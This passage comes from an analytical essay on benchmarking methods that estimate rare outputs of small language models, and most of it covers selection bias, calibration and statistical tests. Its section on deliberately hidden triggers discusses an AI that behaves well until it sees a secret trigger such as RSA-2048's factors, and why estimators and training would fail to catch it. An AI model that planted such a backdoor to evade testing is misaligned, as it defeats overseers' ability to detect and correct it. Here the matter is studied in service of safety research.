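The stress set is useful for finding out why GA-AMLS fails. If an estimate was far too low because of one unlucky run, the fresh runs would usually have been better. Repeated runs mostly agreed closely, so bad luck is unlikely to explain most of the severe failures, and it made sense to examine the assumed tails. The set would also be a sensible place to test an improved version of GA-AMLS, provided that the improvement worked on new targets too.

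The stress set consists of GA-AMLS's worst overestimates, and nobody selected a matching set for QLD, so results on it can't show which method is better overall. QLD would probably do better on this set even if the two methods were equally good overall.

This has happened with tests of language models themselves. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied an algorithm that makes a test harder by removing its easy questions. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the questions they usually answer correctly. Phang and colleagues applied it to four language tests, using each of 18 models in turn, then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

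The tests became harder for nearly every model, especially when a strong model had selected the questions. But the ranking of the models depended on which model was used for selection. A model usually ranked several places lower on questions it had been used to select, and never ranked higher. On the full set of one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent. On the questions selected with the strongest model, none scored above 45 per cent, and the scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank.

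Phang and colleagues also found that human annotators had disagreed about the answers to a disproportionate share of the hard questions. Some of these questions may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. Selecting targets that an estimator underestimates carries a similar risk, because it favours rare targets whose reference counts were too high by chance. This hardly matters for a thousandfold error, but it could account for much of an apparent twofold or threefold error.

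One remedy Phang and colleagues suggest is to select questions using several models, so that no single model is disadvantaged most. A testbed could similarly form a hard group from the targets on which every available estimator has a large error. This would be fairer to the estimators used in the selection, but it would give a new estimator that makes different mistakes an unfair advantage over them. Phang and colleagues note that using several models would not stop the selection from favouring questions with doubtful answers.

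Groups based on the reference run have no such bias, and they can support claims such as "GA-AMLS has the lower loss on targets with counts from 50 to 199". Other people can also use them to recalculate the ranking for a different mix of targets. But the reference run normally yields only a count, so these groups separate targets by rarity and not by other sources of difficulty.

A reference run could provide more information if it also saved the inputs that triggered each target. With 256 targets spread evenly over the band, this would mean storing about 1.2 million short inputs per cell. Before running any estimator, testers could then check whether a few tokens appear unusually often among a target's triggers, which would suggest that a search can find triggers one token at a time. They could also run the model on the saved inputs to measure how evenly QLD's two parts contribute and how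 far the activations lie in the tails. These checks would work poorly for the rarest targets, since a target with a count of 5 would have only five saved inputs.

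## Choices that favour one kind of estimator

The reference run also determines which tokens can be targets. This restriction helps some estimators and hides the faults of others, as do the testers' choices about how to define a target, count the budget, tune the methods and score the results.

### Tokens that never appeared

A token can be a target only if it was the top output for at least five of the 4.3 billion random inputs. Every target therefore has triggers that random sampling can find, and usually an enormous number of them. For example, if the most common token in the english distribution makes up 5 per cent of the text, the most likely input is that token repeated 25 times, with a probability of 3 × 10⁻³³. Even if every trigger were that likely, a target with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would need 3 × 10²³ different triggers.

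Such a cell cannot include an output with a single hidden trigger. Yet the Alignment Research Center became interested in estimation partly because a thorough search for bad inputs may take too much computation. The finding that importance sampling outperforms activation extrapolation comes from outputs that have many triggers compared with that case.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that search can fail where other methods succeed. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash, so ITGIS and MHIS would return zero for any particular output. But the probability is easy to estimate. Treating the bits as fair coin flips gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

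A weaker version of the example would fall inside the band and satisfy the admission rule. Suppose a model outputs "violin" whenever the hash of its input begins with 24 zeros. This has probability 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the reference run would contain about 256 triggers. Like the checksum described earlier, the hash offers no partial matches to guide a search, so an importance sampler with 65,536 calls would have about a 1 in 256 chance of finding a trigger. Such targets are probably missing because nothing in web text or code would train a small model to compute a hash.

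The hash example favours estimators that work from the structure of the model's calculation, which QLD does only in a limited way. Suppose each of the 24 bits had its own coordinate in the final activations, and "violin" won when the number of zeros reached 24. QLD would separate out the direction that counts the zeros. That part alone would determine whether the event occurs, and in such cases QLD has no advantage over plain sampling. The highest count among 65,536 random inputs would usually be 21 or 22, and recombining the parts could not raise it. Measuring how often each bit is zero and multiplying the 24 frequencies would give a good estimate from a few thousand inputs.

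Wu calls this kind of estimate deductive, and his thesis gives an example of how wrong it can be. One can estimate the number of completed Sudoku grids by counting the ways to fill the nine boxes correctly and then treating the 18 rows and columns as independent constraints. This gives about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Assuming independence suits hash functions unusually well because their designers made them look random. The parts of a trained model probably depend on one another much more.

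Leaving out unseen tokens also favours the activation methods, QLD and GA-AMLS. These methods base their estimates on artificial activations, and Parulekar and Liu point out that some of these may not correspond to any real input. Either method could therefore assign a sizeable probability to an output that the model never gives, whereas ITGIS and MHIS would correctly return zero. The testbed cannot reveal this error because every target in it has appeared. This could matter a good deal for QLD, whose overestimates grow as targets get rarer.

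Testers could look for false alarms using the existing reference runs. If the model never produced a token on any of 2³² inputs, the token's probability is below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95 per cent confidence, so an estimate of 10⁻⁷ would be at least 140 times too high. Neither loss function works with a reference probability of zero, but testers could report how many unseen tokens each method estimates at above 10⁻⁸.

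### Deliberately hidden triggers

A more serious objection concerns AI systems that choose their own triggers. David Matolcsi (2025), a former researcher at the Center, raised it in a forum post on low probability estimation. The Center recommends his posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, to readers interested in objections to its plans.

Matolcsi's example, which comes from Paul Christiano, an adviser on Wu and Hilton's project, makes the earlier cryptographic puzzle concrete. An AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a public challenge because it is so hard to factorise. The AI can check a proposed answer almost instantly, but testers guessing random numbers of the right length would find a factor roughly once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts.

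In the hash example, a good estimator gives a useful answer even though search fails. Here, even a perfect estimator would return something like 10⁻³⁰⁸, which would be no use to the testers. Matolcsi adds that training the model to lower this estimate would probably not change its plan, because the training signal would be too weak to stand out from the noise. His objection applies to every kind of estimator, so it is no reason to prefer activation extrapolation to search.

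According to Matolcsi, the Center accepts the problem and expects to need more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation. It might instead rely on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model produces an output for unusual internal reasons. He knows of no proposed solution within low probability estimation.

Hilton comes closest to a reply in his talk, with his idea of specifying a distribution by a condition. Testers could apply it here by asking how likely bad behaviour is when the prompt contains a correct factorisation, without knowing the factors themselves. But they would have to think of this trigger in advance, and neither QLD nor GA-AMLS could use the condition, because both start from sampled inputs.

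Hilton also described the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that exploits the model's structure can estimate it at least as well. He made an exception for backdoors, hidden triggers built into a model. There may be no efficient way to tell whether a model has a backdoor, so the algorithm might need "advice", extra information that reveals the hidden structure. It is unclear where testers would get this advice.

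Matolcsi calls the 2024 result negative for the Center's methods, since the method inspired by its ideas lost to the baseline. When a reader asked about the paper, he added that these were only first experiments and that the evidence wasn't conclusive. The lack of hidden triggers in the testbed is a partial defence of activation extrapolation in general, but a weak defence of QLD, which would probably fail on many such triggers too.

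Wu and Hilton give another reason to continue working on activation extrapolation. Developers could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that lead to the bad output and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could provide a new training signal that doesn't depend on finding such inputs. The testbed measures only the accuracy of the estimates, so its results don't reflect this possible advantage.

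### Single tokens and linear conditions

Using single tokens as targets suits the activation methods. The model's last step computes each logit as a weighted sum of 512 activations, so one token beats another when the activation vector lies on one side of a flat boundary. For the target to win, the vector has to be on the target's side of 48,261 such boundaries, one for each other token. The region where the target wins is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

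QLD uses this property twice. To find the shortest winning vector, it repeatedly picks a condition that the vector violates and moves the vector to the nearest point that satisfies that condition. Whenever the vector satisfies all the conditions, QLD shrinks it by 1 per cent. The procedure relies on convexity to reach the winning region.

QLD then counts the winning pairs. For any given remainder, the values of the other part that make the target win form a single interval, because of convexity. QLD sorts its 65,536 values of that part and looks up how many fall in each interval. This takes about two million steps, whereas checking every pair would take 4.3 billion.

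GA-AMLS assumes less about the region's shape. It works slightly earlier in the model, before a rescaling step called LayerNorm, where the boundaries need not be exactly flat. It needs only a score that shows how close the target is to having the highest logit, and uses the target's logit minus the highest competing logit. But it does require a single vector to determine the outcome, so that it can move that vector slightly and calculate the new score without running the rest of the model.

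Some longer targets would keep this structure. Suppose the target is the exact phrase "tree fell down", with one token per word. A tester could append the phrase to each input, run the model once, and record the activation vector from which the model predicts each of the three words. The model writes the phrase if and only if each vector lies in the winning region for its word. Joining the three vectors gives one vector of 1,536 numbers, and the winning region is still convex. QLD could run on this vector, although a single direction would probably account for less of the outcome than it does in 512 dimensions.

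The structure is lost when many different texts count as the same behaviour. Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". The inputs are as simple as the testbed's, but even with the testbed's vocabulary, about 10⁴⁶⁸ sequences of 100 tokens could come before the ending, and the activations at the end depend on which one the model has written. So no single region of the final activation space at one position corresponds to the event. Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible.

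Importance sampling would at least be possible in principle. Wu and Hilton note that any method for finding bad inputs can be turned into an importance sampler if the necessary probability ratios can be computed. Importance sampling might still return zero for Matolcsi's example. Real failures usually involve longer outputs, so the results for QLD and GA-AMLS may not carry over to them.

### How the budget is counted

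The limit of about 65,536 model calls applies to each target separately, which helps ITGIS and MHIS. They need new inputs for every target, so they use at least 17 million calls for a cell with 256 targets. QLD reuses the same 65,536 activations for every target. If plain sampling could share 17 million calls among the targets, a token with probability 10⁻⁶ would appear about 17 times, enough for a rough estimate. Separate budgets make much more sense for someone worried about one output than for someone checking hundreds.

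Counting only model calls towards the budget favours GA-AMLS, because after recording its activations it scores a large number of artificial ones that don't count. At a probability of one in a billion, moving each of 2,000 activations 900 times at each of about 23 levels requires some 41 million scores. On the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu report around 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per target for GA-AMLS, compared with 6.9 × 10¹³ for MHIS and 2.3 × 10¹³ for ITGIS, though the ITGIS figure excludes computing gradients. With as much arithmetic as GA-AMLS used, MHIS could have made about 40 times as many steps and might have found triggers for some of the targets it missed.

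### Tuning on easier targets

Both papers tuned their methods on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so nobody could fit the settings to the test targets. The drawback is that the best settings may change as targets get rarer. ITGIS and MHIS each have a temperature T, and a lower one favours promising inputs more strongly. In an idealised case, the target's logit follows a bell curve and the target wins when its logit passes a threshold. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the mean, the best temperature is proportional to 1/z. The last two columns are calculations for a temperature tuned at 10⁻⁴, the middle of the tuning range:

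| Target's probability | z | Temperature too high by a factor of | Increase in samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 | 1 | None |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 | 1.4 | About 4 times |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 | 1.6 | About 19 times |

Each of Wu and Hilton's nine candidate temperatures is 1.5 times the one before, so the mismatch is only about one step on their scale. In the idealised case, 65,536 samples would still give an error below 5 per cent at a probability of 10⁻⁹. The tuning range alone is therefore unlikely to explain the real methods' large errors and frequent zeros. Wu and Hilton expect tuning with more and rarer tokens to improve these methods moderately.

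The temperatures may have been a greater handicap in 2026. Parulekar and Liu reused the values Wu and Hilton had chosen to minimise the Itakura–Saito loss, but scored the results with a loss that penalises zeros much more heavily. On the four-layer model, ITGIS had its highest losses, 1,520 and 940, on hex and icl, the two distributions with the highest temperatures. It barely changes the input distribution at those temperatures, so it probably missed many targets. Tuning on the same 100 tokens with the new loss might have given lower temperatures.

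QLD has no temperature to tune. When Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS, the thin-tailed bell-curve versions typically had about five times the loss of otherwise identical heavy-tailed versions. Even fairly common tokens were therefore enough to rule out thin tails.

### The calibration fit

Before scoring, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b. They fitted a, b and c for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss against the reference probabilities.

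This fit can remove systematic errors but not random ones. Suppose a method returns 10⁻⁴ for a target with probability 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for one with probability 10⁻⁹, with the same pattern in between. Its estimates are ten times too high at the top of the band and a thousand times too high at the bottom. Setting a = 1,000, c = 2 and b = 0 makes every estimate exact. However, squaring the estimates would double any random errors on a logarithmic scale.

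The important constant for ITGIS and MHIS is b, because the fit changes every zero estimate to b. A method that returned zero for every target would therefore get the same score as the best constant guess (2.62 on the four-layer model) instead of an infinitely bad one. The fit can also help QLD, because QLD tends to overestimate, but it helps most with methods that often return zero.

To guard against overfitting, Wu and Hilton leave out each target in turn, fit the curve to the others (usually 255), apply it to the one left out, and average the losses. The curve's three constants are therefore never fitted to the target used to test them. But the other targets come from the same band, so the fit still gives every method information about where the band lies.

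Parulekar and Liu object that a user would not have this information. Their loss uses the reference probabilities to score and weight the estimates, but never to change them. A compromise would be to fit the curve on the 100 easier tokens and apply it unchanged to the band. A user could do this too, and it might correct some of QLD's overestimation. It would help less with estimates of zero, because a value of b fitted to common tokens would be far too high for rare ones.

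### The four-layer ranking with and without the fit

The order of the methods on the four-layer model changes completely between the two papers. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable:

| Estimator | 2024, Itakura–Saito, with fit | 2024, squared log error, with fit | 2026, shifted-power (α = 1.5), no fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.48 | 2.81 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 4.04 | 707 |
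| QLD | 2.16 | 4.98 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | – | – | 28 |
| Best constant | 2.62 | 6.98 | – |

The Itakura–Saito loss penalises underestimates more heavily than the 2026 loss in the last column, but that alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Wu and Hilton also used squared log error, which is symmetric, with a new fit. MHIS still came first, and QLD was still behind both search methods.

The change in scoring probably accounts for most of the fall of ITGIS and MHIS, since both papers used the same algorithms and temperatures for them. Calculating from the published formula and group sizes gives an average loss of roughly 600 in the last column for a method that returns zero for every target, assuming targets are evenly spread within each count group. ITGIS did no better than this without the fit, but clearly better with it. Its raw estimates must therefore have contained some information about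 which targets were rarer, which the fit made useful.

The size of the penalty for zero estimates is also a choice. In the 2026 loss, a zero estimate for a target with probability p receives a penalty of about 2√(p/ε) − 4. Making ε a hundred times larger would reduce the penalty for the most common targets to about a tenth. Parulekar and Liu found that the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as ε increased, and that their position relative to QLD and GA-AMLS changed at the largest values.

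For QLD, the code changed as well as the scoring, because Parulekar and Liu fixed the tolerance bug mentioned earlier. The search for the shortest winning vector should ignore tiny violations of a condition. The original code instead treated a condition as violated even when the vector satisfied it by a tiny margin, so it kept correcting vectors that were already acceptable. Some of QLD's rise could come from the bug fix, so the comparison cannot show how much is due to removing the fit.

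Scoring both versions of QLD with and without the fit would separate the two effects. Applying the fit to the 2026 estimates would require no more model calls and would show where GA-AMLS ranks under the 2024 rules. GA-AMLS might also gain from the fit, because b would raise its most extreme underestimates.

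## How many targets and input distributions a ranking needs

The testbed has 5,926 targets, but they are not independent. They come from only eight input distributions and three models, and targets from the same distribution tend to favour the same estimator. Their number therefore can't be compared directly with the minimum of 1,000 questions that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for a new test of language models. That minimum is based on an example that needs 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference in accuracy reliably.

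### Where the uncertainty comes from

Let d be estimator A's loss minus estimator B's on one target. Wu and Hilton test every distribution on every model, and each of the 24 cells has its own targets, since a token can lie in the band for one model and outside it for another. The difference on a single target is then a sum of five parts:

d = μ + distribution effect + model effect + combination effect + target effect.

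Here μ is the average difference over all the distributions and models to which the ranking is supposed to apply. With D distributions, M models and T targets per cell, and with effects that vary independently, the measured average difference has variance

σ²_D/D + σ²_M/M + σ²_DM/(DM) + σ²_T/(DMT).

The first term reflects how much A's advantage varies between distributions in a way that all models share. For example, MHIS does worse than ITGIS on spanish at every model size. The second reflects how much the advantage varies between models across all distributions. The third reflects variation specific to particular combinations of model and distribution. On icl, for example, ITGIS does better on the one-layer model and MHIS does better on the four-layer model. The last reflects differences between targets within a cell.

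T appears only in the last term. A tester who runs 1,000 hexadecimal targets instead of 256 gets a better measurement of how the estimators do on hexadecimal strings, but learns nothing more about how they would do on Chinese text or tables of numbers.

The published losses give a rough idea of the sizes. An analysis of variance of the 24 differences between ITGIS and MHIS in Wu and Hilton's tables gives about 0.12 for σ²_D, 0.05 for σ²_M, and 0.39 for σ²_DM and σ²_T/T together. Cell averages cannot separate those last two, so suppose that d has a standard deviation of 3 within a cell. This is a guess, but a fairly cautious one, since the loss of the best constant has a standard deviation of 1.9 when targets are evenly spread over the band. It makes σ²_T/T about 0.035 and leaves 0.355 for σ²_DM. The formula then gives these standard errors for the average difference:

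| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 8 distributions, 3 models, 256 targets per cell (as in the testbed) | 0.221 |
| The same with 64 targets per cell | 0.231 |
| The same with 2,560 targets per cell | 0.218 |
| 16 distributions, 3 models, 256 targets per cell | 0.182 |
| 8 distributions, 6 models, 256 targets per cell | 0.180 |

The average difference is only 0.10. Using ten times as many targets would hardly reduce its standard error, but doubling the number of distributions would reduce it by almost a fifth. The estimate for models is especially poor because it comes from just three models, which also differ systematically in depth.

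Groups of related test items are called clusters, and ignoring them can make results look much more precise than they are. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large. In the four-layer model, treating all 1,927 targets as independent would give a standard error of about 0.07 for the gap between ITGIS and MHIS, again assuming a standard deviation of 3. Treating the distributions as clusters gives 0.28, so the 1,927 targets give only as much precision as about 120 independent ones. The correlation between targets in the same distribution is only about 0.06, but it has this large an effect because each cluster contains so many targets.

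The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. When its method estimates uncertainty by resampling, it resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. The equivalent for this testbed would be to resample whole distributions.

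### Repeated runs

All the estimators use random numbers, so a second run on the same target can give a different estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on ordinary tests and found that this kind of noise, which comes from generating different answers to the same question, typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 8 percentage points for a significant result when each answers every problem once. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

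In the testbed, by contrast, variation between runs was small. Across Parulekar and Liu's five runs of GA-AMLS and QLD on 264 targets, it accounted for at most 1.2 per cent of the variance of the log error in any cell, with a median of 0.2 per cent. Averaging five runs removes four fifths of that variation, so it would reduce the total variance by less than 1 per cent. Adding two or three targets to a cell of 256 would help as much.

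The five runs may have shared one stored set of activations per cell, as the close agreement between QLD's runs suggests. If so, these figures don't show how the results would change with newly drawn inputs. An unlucky set would affect every target in the cell, so adding targets would not average out the error. A fresh set needs only 65,536 model calls, and one or two per cell would show whether this matters.

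Parulekar and Liu also didn't rerun ITGIS or MHIS. Estimates from those methods may vary more between runs, because finding a single triggering input can turn a zero estimate into a positive one.

### Testing the 2024 gaps

Wu and Hilton plot each method's average loss with a band of one standard error, based on the eight distributions. Checking whether two bands overlap ignores the fact that both methods were tested on the same distributions. Miller recommends subtracting one method's score from the other's on each item, then calculating the standard error of the differences.

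Pairing makes a large difference when comparing QLD and ITGIS on the four-layer model. ITGIS leads by 0.24. If the two averages came from unrelated sets of distributions, this gap would have a standard error of 0.20 and could easily be due to chance. But the two methods tend to have high losses on the same distributions, with a correlation of 0.90, so the paired differences vary much less and the standard error falls to 0.07. Pairing doesn't help when comparing ITGIS and MHIS on the same model, because the correlation between their losses is about zero.

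The table gives the paired results, calculated from the published losses with the eight distributions as the sample. A positive gap means the first method has the higher loss. The t statistic is the average gap divided by its standard error.

| Comparison | Layers | Average gap | Standard deviation across distributions | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS minus MHIS | 1 | −0.18 | 0.64 | −0.8 |
| | 2 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
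| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| QLD minus ITGIS | 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| | 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3.5 |
| | 4 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.5 |
| QLD minus MHIS | 1 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| | 2 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 1.8 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 2.7 |

For eight distributions, t must be above 2.36 or below −2.36 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The familiar threshold of 1.96 assumes a large sample. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer et al., 2025) warns against that assumption in small evaluations, and found that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also perform poorly there.

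Three of the nine gaps pass the threshold, and QLD does worse in all three. None of the gaps between ITGIS and MHIS comes close to the threshold. The evidence is therefore weak that, across input distributions in general, ITGIS is better on small models and MHIS is better on large ones.

Running nine tests also makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent and the methods equally good, at least one test would pass at the 0.05 level with a probability of 37 per cent. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. Holm's procedure corrects for the number of tests by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, or 0.0056, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. The smallest p-value here is about 0.010, so none of the nine gaps is significant after the correction.

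Averaging each distribution's gap over the three models would reduce the number of tests to one per pair of methods. ITGIS then beats QLD on all eight distributions, with a t of 3.8 and a p-value of 0.007, which passes Holm's first threshold for three tests, 0.017. MHIS's lead over QLD, with a t of 2.1, does not pass. The best-supported result of 2024 is that ITGIS beats QLD on these three models, though this result applies to the QLD code before the bug fix.

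These comparisons also depend on the choice of loss. With squared log error, the t-statistic for ITGIS's lead over MHIS on the one-layer model changes from −0.8 to −1.8, while the t-statistic for MHIS's lead on the four-layer model stays at 1.6. QLD's deficit against ITGIS passes the unadjusted threshold on the one-layer and two-layer models, but no longer on the four-layer model.

### What the eight distributions represent

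Wu and Hilton chose the eight distributions by hand, but these tests treat them as a random sample from a larger population, which nobody has defined. The distributions also aren't fully independent. For example, the `colon` and `if` distributions both consist of Python tokens with the same kind of weighting, and on the four-layer model they favour MHIS by almost the same amount, 0.96 and 0.92. Counting them as one distribution lowers the t statistic for ITGIS versus MHIS from 1.6 to 1.2.

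If the testbed was meant to rank methods only on these eight distributions, the uncertainty in the ranking comes only from the choice of targets and the randomness of the runs. Wang makes the same point about a driving test with published questions, where candidates need to know only those questions. On the four-layer model, the gap of 0.44 between ITGIS and MHIS is about six times the standard error from targets alone, under the earlier assumption about their spread. MHIS is therefore almost certainly better than ITGIS on average over these eight distributions, but it is less certain that it would also be better on another eight.

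The second question seems more important, because few people have a practical interest in random capitals after "He screamed". Testers could define it more precisely by listing, say, 100 combinations of text source and format, including many languages and programming languages, and drawing from the list at random. The result would then apply to that list, and anyone who thought the list too narrow could say what was missing.

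### How many distributions would settle the gaps

Miller gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a difference δ. For a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD²/δ² = 7.85 × SD²/δ².

Here n is the number of distributions, rather than the number of questions as in his setting, and SD is the standard deviation of the gap across those distributions. For ITGIS and MHIS on the four-layer model, n = 7.85 × 0.78²/0.44², or about 24 distributions.

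Retrieval researchers measure more directly how much a result depends on the test set. They compare search engines on a set of topics, and an engine's performance varies greatly from topic to topic. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, estimated how often a different set of topics of the same size would change the conclusion. These error rates were higher than they had expected.

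A small version of this check is possible here. Eight distributions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and one can count the splits in which the two groups favour different methods. The table shows both calculations:

| Comparison | Distributions needed (1, 2, 4 layers) | Splits that disagree, out of 35 (1, 2, 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | 98; about 2,200; 24 | 16; 29; 4 |
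| QLD and ITGIS | 23; 5; 5 | 4; 0; 0 |
| QLD and MHIS | 111; 19; 9 | 18; 3; 0 |

The split counts exaggerate the disagreement when the overall gap is close to zero, because a lead in one group then comes with a deficit in the other. They still show that four distributions can establish little about some of these pairs. On the one-layer model, nearly half of the splits would lead two testers to opposite conclusions about ITGIS and MHIS.

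The sample sizes are also rough. The smallest are somewhat too low because the formula uses the large-sample threshold. More importantly, all of them are calculated as if the measured gap were the true gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the four-layer gap between ITGIS and MHIS runs from −0.21 to 1.10. If the true gap were 0.22, half the measured value, the test would need about 97 distributions. Even if the true gap were the measured 0.44, a test with eight distributions would detect it less than a third of the time.

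Recommendations for retrieval tests have varied just as widely. *A few good topics* reports that Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen wrote in 1976 that fewer than 75 requests were of little use and that 1,000 were sometimes needed. In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) set the minimum at 25 and preferred 50, but called for many more than 50 for some measures. Later work on statistical power arrived at 150. These numbers differ partly because the required sample depends on the measure and on the size of the difference to be detected. Both also matter here, where one testbed needs anywhere from 5 to 2,200 distributions.

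### One distribution can decide a result

An average can be sensitive to a single input distribution. In the 2026 comparison of GA-AMLS and QLD on the two-layer model, the two methods nearly tie at α = 1.5, but GA-AMLS clearly wins if hex is left out. The t statistic for the gap rises from 0.1 to 3.7, even with one fewer distribution. Including hex obscures GA-AMLS's lead on the others because it pulls the averages together and makes the gap vary so much between distributions that almost no average gap would be significant.

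The result therefore depends on how much weight hex gets. When hex gets one eighth of the weight, GA-AMLS leads by 3 points. When every target counts equally, hex gets less weight and GA-AMLS leads by 13 points. If the testbed had included a ninth distribution that behaved exactly like hex, QLD would have won by 20 points. The eight distributions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and in every split QLD wins in the group with hex and GA-AMLS wins in the other.

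Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, discusses this problem for classifiers. He treats each data set as one observation, so his sample size corresponds to the number of input distributions here. He warns that an average lets a total failure on one data set outweigh fair results on the rest. The t-test has the same weakness. With fewer than about 30 data sets, it also requires the differences between classifiers' scores to be roughly normally distributed, which cannot be confirmed from so few data sets.

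The simplest alternative is to count wins. GA-AMLS beats QLD on all eight distributions with the one-layer model and on six of eight with each of the other models. If the methods were equally good, the probability that one of them would win all eight is 0.8 per cent, and the probability that one would win at least six is 29 per cent. Demšar's table of critical values lists seven wins out of eight as significant at the 5 per cent level, though the exact probability of one method winning at least seven is 7 per cent.

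Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which makes some use of the sizes of the differences. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks for each method's wins. On the two-layer model, QLD wins on english, the smallest difference (rank 1), and on hex, the largest (rank 8), so its total is 9 and GA-AMLS's is 27. With eight distributions, the smaller total must be 3 or less for significance, so this test finds no significant difference between the methods either. But hex now counts only as the largest difference, so the result would be the same if GA-AMLS's loss there were half as large or ten times as large.

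With more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks all the methods on each distribution and asks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. On the four-layer model in 2024, the average ranks are 1.50 for MHIS, 2.00 for ITGIS, 3.13 for QLD and 3.38 for GLD. The Friedman test finds a significant difference somewhere among them. A follow-up, the Nemenyi test, then requires any two methods to differ by at least

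2.569 × √(4 × 5/(6 × 8)) = 1.66

in average rank, where 4 is the number of methods and 8 the number of distributions. Only MHIS and GLD differ by this much. MHIS and QLD, at 1.63, just miss. García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful procedures for comparing every pair of methods, which might have detected that gap.

With eight input distributions, the smallest p-value that either the sign test or the Wilcoxon test can give is 0.0078, which requires one estimator to beat the other on all eight. Holm's first threshold for nine comparisons is 0.0056, so no result could have been significant, however large the differences. Adding a ninth distribution would have made a significant result possible.

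They also discard information that a user may need. Someone relying on GA-AMLS's estimates for an unfamiliar kind of input would want to know that it can fail as badly as it did on hex. Dropping hex from the average would hide this, and a count of wins would include it only as one loss among eight. It seems best to report the average, the number of wins and the result on the worst distribution together.

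Some results from 2026 hold on every measure, and no reasonable reweighting of the distributions would reverse them. With α = 2, hex makes up about nine tenths of each method's total loss on the two-layer model, so the published averages mostly reflect hex. But QLD has a lower loss than GA-AMLS in all 24 cells, so its lead at that setting doesn't depend on any one distribution. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beats MHIS and ITGIS in 23 of the 24 cells each, usually by a wide margin.

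### Dividing a limited budget

Testing extra targets takes little compute compared with a reference run, which uses as many model calls as ITGIS would need for 65,536 targets, more than the model's entire vocabulary. A tester who has already done the reference run may as well use a few hundred targets, especially to compare the estimators at different levels of rarity. However, most of those targets add little to the overall ranking.

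Each new distribution needs its own reference run for every model, but the runs could be shorter. Twenty-four distributions with runs a third as long would take the same compute as the current eight. To keep the minimum count at 5, the lowest reference probability would have to rise from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. Losing about half a decade of the band to triple the number of distributions looks like a good tradeoff for a ranking, but a poor one for studying the rarest outputs.

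Fewer targets per distribution would be enough. With 64 targets instead of 256, and the same assumed spread between targets, the number of distributions needed to confirm the four-layer gap between ITGIS and MHIS rises only from 24 to about 28. The total number of targets falls from 6,144 to 1,792. This reduction matters most for slow estimators such as GA-AMLS, which takes about seven minutes per target on the two-layer model.

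Software can handle the analysis. *evalci* (2026) describes a library whose methods, all decades old, include paired comparisons, clustered errors and corrections for multiple tests. Deciding which gaps are worth resolving is harder. Confirming ITGIS's lead of 0.18 on the one-layer model would take about 98 distributions, but a difference that small would rarely affect the choice of estimator. Testers could instead decide in advance how large a gap would matter, choose the number of distributions needed to detect it, and report anything smaller as a tie.

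## How many models, and which

Adding input distributions makes a comparison more precise, but only for the models it includes, and the testbed has only three. Wu and Hilton took them from a collection that Nanda and Bloom released in 2022. The testbed has one network per depth, which is too few to separate the effect of depth from differences between training runs, even though all three share the same width, vocabulary and training data. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with identical designs end up with different weights and somewhat different behaviour.

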